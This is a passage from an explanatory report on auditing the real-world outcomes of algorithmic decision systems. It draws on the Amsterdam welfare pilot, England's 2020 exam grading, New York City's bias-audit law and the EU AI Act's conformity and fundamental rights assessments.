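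A larger omission is that none of the reported results from the advance tests, which all counted flags, cover how long an investigation delayed a payment or what the applicant went through during it. The Participation Council had asked whether the system would benefit claimants, and the city's measurements covered only part of that question. The Council was right to fear discrimination, but it had not said against whom, and such a general warning is easier to get right than the city's numbers.

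### Was stopping a success?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The project team had wanted about another year of testing. The city shelved the project altogether in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the total was less than a quarter of what it had hoped to save in one year.

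Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, regards the outcome as "a bit like no decision", because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Berkers has a point, since the model should be judged against the caseworkers.

Even so, the city's decision to stop was right given the available numbers. A tool that flags more people and is correct about the same share of them causes more needless investigations. That was reason enough to stop without settling the argument about bias. The pilot worked as a safeguard against a failed forecast. An auditor who had approved that forecast would have been wrong about all three effects the city could measure.

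### A forecast that was right about the country and wrong for pupils

In England, the problem was an effect that the regulator could have calculated. The government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award grades. Schools proposed a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's model predicted the spread of grades at each school from its results over the previous three years, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier attainment, and then assigned those grades in rank order. In subjects where a school entered five pupils or fewer, pupils received the grades their teachers had proposed.

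Ofqual consulted on the principles in April and described its approach in July. It published the full technical report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day results came out for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 exams, and a large minority of entries got a different grade from the one the pupil had earned. The test also made the model look more accurate than it would be in 2020, because it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which teachers did not have that year.

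Nationally, the results were much as planned. The share of A-level entries graded A or above was 27.6%, up from 25.2% the year before. The teachers' proposed grades would have raised it to nearly 38%. Ofqual compared the gaps between demographic groups with those of earlier years and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

The individual results were far harder to defend. The model lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had proposed, and it lowered about 3.5%, or roughly 25,000 entries, by two grades or more. A strong pupil could lose a university place because earlier pupils at the same school had done poorly. Private schools, which more often have very small classes, kept more of their teachers' grades. Their share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Pupils protested, and on 17 August Ofqual gave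 everyone the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

None of this required a prediction of human behaviour. Schools had sent in their rankings by mid-June, so Ofqual had two months to count the pupils who would fall two grades and check whether an appeal could help them before universities filled their places. Teachers' grades were generous on average, and a lowered grade was not necessarily unfair. But Ofqual judged the model mainly by whether it kept national standards steady, as Ofqual was required to do, whereas an outcome audit would have started with the effects on pupils.

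### An estimate that came true

The clearest example of a successful forecast is one of ridership on the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) around San Francisco. Before BART was fully running, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters and worked out how travel time and cost affected their choice between car and bus. From this they forecast that 6.3% of commuters would take BART. The official forecast was 15%, and the measured share was 6.2%. In his 2000 Nobel lecture, McFadden conceded that the close match was partly luck, given the margin of error.

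McFadden's team had observed people making the kind of choice it wanted to predict, and it needed only one average for a large population. An auditor is sometimes in that position, for instance when an insurer changes the wording of its denial letters and has years of records on who appealed after earlier changes. The auditor of a new fraud score usually isn't, because nobody has yet seen how the investigators who will use it treat its scores. Even a correct average would not have protected the pupils in England.

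### What usually stops a system

Amsterdam's decision to stop during a pilot seems to be unusual. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after deployment, and often only once a campaign had attracted attention. Two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department halted a child-welfare screening pilot that had run for four years. Arkansas used an algorithm that cut disabled people's home care, and gave it up after about three years, following a court defeat. Lawyers for patients in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a similar case.

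Most owners who stopped using an algorithm did so voluntarily, without an order from a court or legislature. They rarely reopened decisions they had already made with it. England's exam grades were one of the few exceptions.

The Missouri case comes closest to an outcome audit. The state announced a new algorithm for allocating home care before using it. Legal aid organisations and outside researchers then worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that the coalition could estimate how the algorithm would affect them. According to Johnson and colleagues, some owners who announced their plans this early abandoned the algorithm before it could do harm. But when a forecast stops a project, nobody can find out whether it was accurate, so published comparisons of forecasts with results leave out some of the most useful forecasts.

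The study has a similar gap because Johnson and colleagues selected cases with a public campaign and enough documents to reconstruct events. A company that cancels a product after an internal review would not appear among them, so the 40 cases can't show how often prior assessment works. They do suggest that where assessment was missing or ignored, correction came late and depended on outsiders. Correction took longest where people did not know that an algorithm was involved. Welfare claimants often don't know, whereas chatbot users can see the system's output and post screenshots of it.

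### The record in environmental assessment

Environmental regulators have required forecasts for much longer. In many countries, the developer of a mine, dam or port must first submit an impact statement that predicts, for example, how much dust or polluted water the project will produce. In *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, Ralf Buckley (1991) compared such predictions with monitoring data from across the country, including only those that were quantified, important and testable. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points, where 100% means that the predicted and actual values matched. Accuracy averaged 33% where the damage was worse than predicted and 53% where it was as predicted or milder.

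These were only the predictions that someone had quantified and followed up, since vaguer statements could not be scored. The gap between 33% and 53% matters for setting safety margins, because outcomes that were worse than predicted missed the forecast by more than outcomes that were better. An auditor would be wise to extend the harmful end of a predicted range further than the other end.

In one respect, the effects of AI systems are harder to predict than the behavior of dust and water, which obey stable physical laws. Claims handlers learn, tire and respond to their managers, and a developer may replace the model long before anyone has checked the forecast. A forecast made for one version may be of little use for predicting the effects of the next.

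In other ways, an AI auditor's forecasts are easier to check and act on. A mine is built once, but an insurer makes thousands of similar decisions a month and can log every one. The auditor can compare last month's forecast with this month's denials, and the deployer can assign cases at random, which is impossible with a dam. Changing a system's cut-off is also easier than altering a finished dam. Amsterdam learned within months that its forecasts were wrong. Faster feedback improves the next forecast only if somebody wrote down the last one and kept a comparison group, and only for outcomes that show up quickly. A claims system logs a denial immediately but may never record that the patient went without care.

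### What can be forecast, and what calls for staged use

An auditor can forecast with some confidence whatever follows directly from applying a fixed rule to known cases, such as how many applications a cut-off will flag, how grades will be distributed, and which individuals will do much worse than under the old procedure. Errors in these forecasts come mostly from using the wrong population, as with Amsterdam's training data, or from never doing the count, as with England's pupils. An auditor can also forecast how people will respond on average to a familiar choice, but with a wide margin of error.

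Forecasts are much less reliable when the result depends on how staff treat an unfamiliar recommendation, how applicants adapt, or whether a correction for bias still works for next year's applicants. Forecasts of small differences between groups are especially unreliable, because even a pilot may be too small to detect them. When outcomes are this hard to predict, a deployer should introduce the system in stages, starting with a pilot it is prepared to stop.

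Staged use is not always possible. England could not give algorithmic grades to a tenth of its pupils and wait a year to see how they fared, because all the pupils were competing for the same university places that August. When a decision affects everyone at once and can't easily be undone, the deployer has to do a full trial run on the real cases, examine what happens to the people who lose most, and have a working appeals process ready before releasing the results. If there's no time for that, a simpler rule that people can check for themselves may be safer, even if it is less accurate on average.

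## How does it relate to a bias audit?

A bias audit compares a system's results or errors across demographic groups. An outcome audit has to include that comparison, because discrimination is one of the harms it forecasts. The comparison is not enough, though, because a system can treat men and women equally and still leave both worse off. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and researchers and state officials have examined how the requirement works.

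### What New York City requires

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer is responsible for the audit even if a vendor built the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The vendor may hire an auditor and share the results with its customers. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

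The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the city's bias audit law to cases where an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a score counts for 40% of a hiring decision, the employer needs a bias audit when no other criterion counts for as much, but not when the interview counts for 45%. An outcome audit would cover the score in both cases because it materially shapes the decision.

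The auditor calculates results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. Before using the tool, the employer must publish these results on its website. It must also publish the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool. The employer must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, but it does not have to offer them another way to be assessed.

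The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day for breaking Local Law 144, for example by using a tool without an audit.

Like an outcome audit, a bias audit must come before the tool is first used. An employer that has never used the tool has no results of its own, so the auditor uses either other employers' records or test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool.

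### How the impact ratio works

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 0.20 and 0.15, and the impact ratio for women is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

US employers often judge such numbers by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines. Federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disproportionately excludes a group. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, and selecting ten more women would raise it to 0.80. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, because an employer below 0.8 may be able to justify its procedure and one above it can still be liable.

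For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about Local Law 144. The law doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, but in nine of the interviews, auditors described the rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients.

One flaw is that the ratio doesn't account for sample size. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the example about 0.3% of the time. If the employer had selected 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce such a gap about a third of the time.

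When a tool only scores applicants and leaves the selection to the employer, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares those shares.

Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can hide a large disparity if the employer's cut-off is far from the median. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. The employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men. That is 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33, but the employer has to publish only the ratio of 1.0.

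### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose the employer that selected 200 men and 150 women replaces its recruiters with a tool that selects 5% of each group. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.0, but the number of women interviewed falls from 150 to 50, and the number of men from 200 to 50. If 300 applicants of each sex are qualified, the tool rejects at least 250 qualified men and 250 qualified women, or 83% of each. A lottery that picked 5% of each group would also score 1.0, although only about 15 of the 50 people it picked from each group would be qualified.

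An outcome auditor would compare the tool with the recruiters and report 250 fewer interviews. Whether that harms applicants depends on who gets hired. If the employer fills as many jobs as before with equally capable people, most of the lost interviews would not have led to a job. If it leaves jobs empty because the tool found too few candidates, qualified people have missed out on jobs.

The ratio also omits other things that an outcome audit has to examine:

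- The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.
- The required categories cover only sex, race and ethnicity. The law omits disability, age and pregnancy, which Groves and colleagues have linked to industry lobbying.
- Every rejection counts the same, whether the applicant has three other offers or has been out of work for a year. The ratio can also look good when rejections are rare but very unequal. A background check that clears 99% of men and 97% of women has an impact ratio of 0.98, although it rejects women three times as often.
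- The audit ends with the hiring or promotion decision, so it misses the pay, pace of work and monitoring that follow.

Pooled data can hide a disparity at a single employer. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine of them select 20% of both groups, while the tenth selects 20% of men and 10% of women, a ratio of 0.5. Together, the ten employers select 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,900 of 10,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer may publish the 0.95 as long as it gave the auditor its own records. The employers may even have used the tool for different types of job.

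### What an applicant learns from a published audit

The city's rule includes a sample audit of an imaginary tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In the sample, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. The ratio is much lower for some other groups, at 0.58 for white applicants compared with Hispanic applicants and 0.33 for Asian women compared with the highest-scoring groups.

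The sample includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, so the 0.33 is very uncertain. A reader can't tell from the results what "culture fit" means, what score leads to an interview, or whether people with high scores do the job well. An employer could publish these results and keep using the tool.

Real audits can be less informative. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 62% of the audits they couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for, and in 86% they couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires.

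One of the published audits rated its results green, yellow or red, and every result was green, for "clear". But the auditor had used only test data, so an applicant who read the audit would learn nothing about how the tool had treated real candidates. Another auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show anything about the tool.

Comparing employers is also difficult for an applicant. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seem to share some underlying results. If so, someone who applied to both JetBlue and Pfizer could have read the same figures in both companies' reports without learning how either company treats its applicants.

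### How many employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. A missing report or notice doesn't show that an employer broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and an outsider can't see how much weight recruiters give to a score. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

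Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The law does not cover all such software, and Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The auditors they interviewed also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Their interviewees may not represent all auditors, since the researchers sent 42 invitations and some auditors who had published audits declined.

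Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8, but in the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because a full audit contains 23 ratios, with two by sex, seven by race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one low ratio.

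Neither count shows how hiring tools perform in general. Employers with poor results have an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Most audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants, so many published ratios could be above 0.8 when the true ratio is below it, or the reverse.

### Enforcement and changes in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and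 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

That department relied on complaints, and its head told the city council in June 2025 that it had received few (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers are sent to the wrong place and applicants may not know that software rejected them.

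The law's requirements do not appear to have changed in 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a single study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change private employers' duties.

Enforcement may become stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to be public, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they published in 2025.

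### The case for a narrow audit

A bias audit is easier to carry out than an outcome audit. Anyone with a list of applicants, their demographic groups and the tool's decisions can calculate every ratio in a spreadsheet, while an outcome audit may need interviews, a silent trial and a pilot with thousands of applicants.

The results of bias audits can also be compared with each other, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset. That would be very hard to do with 116 descriptions of different harms. But even a simple metric needs checking. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

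A precise rule is also easier to enforce. Because the law specifies what an employer must publish, the Comptroller's staff could find problems that the city had missed. If the law had only required employers to "consider the likely effects on applicants", it would have been much harder to prove a violation.

A low ratio can also lead to a broader inquiry under discrimination law. US law prohibits employment practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even unintentionally (known as disparate impact), unless the employer shows that they are related to the job. Even then, the employer can lose if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

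Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2021 to 2025, argues that this gives employers a reason to check whether their software predicts job performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she cites a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

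An outcome auditor would ask whether a hiring tool rejects people who could do the job. Under disparate-impact law, a similar question arises only when groups fare differently. A tool that rejects capable men and women at the same high rate creates no disparate impact by sex, and an employer could use it without having to justify it.

Like a bias auditor, an outcome auditor should calculate impact ratios, but from the employer's own applicants and actual cut-off. The auditor should report these ratios beside each group's selection rate under the existing procedure.

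### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into civil rights law in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. These include the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. The department argues that making employers liable for unequal results, whatever their intent, pressures them to discriminate by race to avoid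 liability.

Burrows replies that the law protects people of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer with a job-related test does not need to favour anyone. Her reply is strongest when the employer has good evidence that its test predicts performance. An employer without such evidence may find it easier to adjust the results than to study the test, which is what the Justice Department fears. Evidence about how many qualified people a tool rejects would help in either case, and an auditor can collect it without sorting applicants by race.

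Workers can still sue over disparate impact, and the courts may reject the reasoning in the Justice Department's opinion. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out.

The EEOC has nevertheless continued to withdraw. It sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). On December 8 it voted to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report their workforce demographics, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). New York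 City's rule takes its categories from the form used for those reports, so the city may have to define them itself.

Local Law 144 remains in force because it is a city law, and its formula for the impact ratio does not depend on the federal guidelines. But it sets no minimum ratio, so employers' main legal reason to act on a low one comes from other discrimination laws. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 is now less likely to face a federal investigation but could still face a private lawsuit.

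State law can fill part of the gap. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, under recent amendments in New York, an employer whose AI system has a discriminatory impact may be liable unless it can show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need. In a state without such a law, an employer that doesn't expect a private lawsuit now has much less reason to calculate the ratio.

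## How does it relate to conformity assessment in the European Union?

New York City requires one published calculation from employers that use hiring software. The European Union regulates the same software as a product, like a lift or a medical device, which must meet certain requirements before anyone may sell it. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets these requirements. The Act came into force in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

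### The logic of product safety

Under EU product law, legislators set general requirements, standards organisations turn these into technical specifications, and the manufacturer shows that its product complies. The manufacturer may then sell the product in every member state. Showing compliance is called conformity assessment, which the law defines as demonstrating whether a product, process or service fulfils "specified requirements", according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026).

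The AI Act calls the manufacturer the "provider", meaning the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

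Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which older product law already requires an outside check, as with many medical devices. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, public benefits or policing. Software that helps decide about job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants normally belongs to the second group.

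Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticise the reliance on older product law. They argue that the resulting classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI, and they doubt that some of the borrowed procedures suit AI systems at all.

### Who checks the system

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system:

- For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider checks its own system and no outsider takes part. This includes hiring and credit.
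- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, a provider that has fully applied the official standards may either check the system itself or go to a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Otherwise it must use a notified body.
- For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment.

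*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three steps for the provider's own check, known as internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider can complete these steps without observing a deployer's staff or talking to the people those staff will make decisions about.

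Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with access to the data used for training and testing. It can demand further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only when other reasonable means of verification have failed. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate and then periodically audits the provider. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

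This examination is serious, but it covers the same requirements. A notified body could refuse a face-recognition system because of poor training data, but it does not have to estimate how many innocent travellers border guards will detain after a false match, or for how long.

### Standards and later changes

Harmonised standards are specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

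If there is no standard to follow and the Commission has issued no substitute specifications, the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, must go to a notified body for outside assessment. The provider of a hiring system still checks itself when there is no standard, but it has more discretion because it must also work out what the requirements mean in practice.

The Commission can extend outside checks to hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III. It must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

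A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count.

Many changes that matter to people don't modify the system. If a lender halves the number of staff who review refusals, the software stays the same, so the conformity assessment remains valid, but an earlier outcome audit would be out of date.

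### How far outcomes enter

The risk management requirement is the part of a conformity assessment that comes closest to examining outcomes. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A provider of hiring software, for example, would almost certainly have to address discrimination.

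But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. Risks from an understaffed appeals office, for example, are left to the deployer. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't specify who judges it or by what measure. No outsider has to check a hiring system before sale, so the provider makes that judgment. Article 9 also sets no baseline, so the provider doesn't have to assess whether applicants will do better or worse than they did with the recruiters whom the software replaces.

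Article 9 requires testing before sale, against metrics and thresholds the provider has set in advance. The provider may include tests in real conditions, which could serve as a pilot, but the Act limits these to six months, extendable once by another six. Even a full year is half as long as the follow-up in the Dane County bail trial, and would miss effects that take longer to appear.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider chooses a metric and declares the result in the instructions for use, which gives deployers a figure to compare. A good result can still mislead if the metric measures the wrong target, as cost was for the US hospital algorithm.

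Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs and the effect builds up over time. For example, a lender's system might learn only from the people it has approved.

### The exemption for systems without significant risk

Some systems with a use listed in Annex III are exempt from all these requirements. Under Article 6(3), such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

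The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, because these are always high-risk. Software that scores applicants on their personal characteristics therefore can't qualify, but software that sorts applications by language probably can.

The weakness is that the provider makes the assessment and nobody has to approve it. The provider documents the assessment before sale and registers the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the documentation. Classification also depends on the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

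Suppose a provider sells a tool that turns each CV into a one-page summary, and regards this as preparatory work. At a busy company, recruiters stop opening the CVs. An applicant can now miss out on an interview because of something the summary omits, so the tool materially influences decisions whatever the provider intended. An outcome auditor would discover this by watching recruiters work for a day.

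The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these questions by February 2026. It issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May and does not appear to have published a final version.

### A sound product with a harmful use

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants. Its loan officers approve 600 in full, offer smaller loans to another 150, who accept them, and refuse the remaining 250. The lender then buys a credit-scoring system and closes the desk where the officers negotiated smaller loans. The system approves 650 applicants in full and recommends refusing 350.

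| | Loan officers | Credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Full loans | 600 | 650 |
| Defaults on full loans | 30 (5%) | 26 (4%) |
| Smaller loans | 150 | 0 |
| Applicants with no loan | 250 | 350 |

The provider has done everything the Act requires. It trained the system on representative data, declared the system's error rates and built an interface that lets staff override a recommendation. The lender follows the instructions and has a trained employee review each refusal. But the employee can only approve or refuse, and agrees that these applicants are too risky for a full loan. The system makes fewer mistakes than the officers did, yet 40% more people get no loan, and some of them will borrow elsewhere at a much higher price.

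The fault lies in the lender's new procedure, which the conformity assessment doesn't examine. The provider couldn't easily have foreseen it either, since another lender might buy the same system and keep offering the smaller loans.

A system can comply with the Act and still be harmful, and Article 82 covers this case. If a national market surveillance authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk. This power helps only after somebody has noticed the harm, and the lender could argue that its decision to close a desk is not a risk presented by the software.

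### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Act's closest match to an outcome audit is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. The deployer performs it before first using a high-risk system, and has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
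- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

This assessment covers much of what an outcome auditor would want to know, and it concerns one deployer's actual use of the system. But few deployers have to write one. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that assess creditworthiness, and insurers that use AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, with an exemption for critical infrastructure. A city that screens job applicants with an AI system must write an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same system need not. The insurance category does not cover claims, so a private insurer that used software like nH Predict to end payments for nursing care might not have to write one either.

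Deployers write the assessment themselves. The Act's preamble suggests that they could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but Article 27 doesn't require it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty doesn't include consulting them. Other laws, such as the EU's directive on platform work, can give workers a larger role.

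The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, and doesn't have to wait for a reply or approval. Public authorities must also publish a summary of the findings in the EU database, but banks and insurers don't have to. Deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching their other main duties, but these fines don't cover Article 27, so the penalty for breaching it will mostly depend on national law.

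In the example, the lender would have to write an assessment because it uses AI to judge creditworthiness. It could state that the system may wrongly refuse some applicants and that they can complain by email. That would address the risks and the complaint procedure without mentioning the smaller loans, since Article 27 doesn't require numbers or a comparison with the old procedure. A conscientious lender might well discover the problem while describing its process, but a lender could also complete every field and miss it.

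The range of rights is also open to dispute. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the Act identifies and argues that AI can affect other rights too.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities.

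The amendments did not change the requirements on risk management and accuracy. They removed machinery from the AI Act's conformity procedures so that machinery law can cover it instead. They also allow the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where other product law gives equivalent protection.

Under the amendments, a provider that claims the exemption in Article 6(3) must still register its system and state in the public entry which condition it relies on. It no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons, so outsiders have less information to check the claim.

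Older systems benefit most from the delay. If a provider puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling identical copies to new customers. A lender that uses an unchanged older system would not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment either. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

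Denmark's standards body reports in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that work on the standards is continuing despite the postponement. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to be more open about how that work proceeds. Her request also matters for outcomes, because a standard that specifies tolerable error rates would determine how much harm a provider may leave in place.

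No official form for the fundamental rights impact assessment appears to be available yet, and the law firm activemind.legal describes it as still in development. The July amendments direct the EU's AI Office to develop the form and allow deployers to reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that privacy law may already require of them. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) has already proposed the main elements of a template. Adding the question "What happens to these people now?" would bring the official form much closer to an outcome audit.

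### Should market access depend on outcomes?

There is a good case for leaving outcomes out of conformity assessment. A provider needs to know whether it may sell a product before it starts selling it. If 500 employers buy a hiring system, they will use different cut-offs, give recruiters different amounts of time and replace different procedures, so the provider would need 500 forecasts. Authorities in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same software, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them. Forecasts can also be badly wrong, as Amsterdam's were. An inspector can establish much more easily that a provider failed to keep logs or never tested its system.

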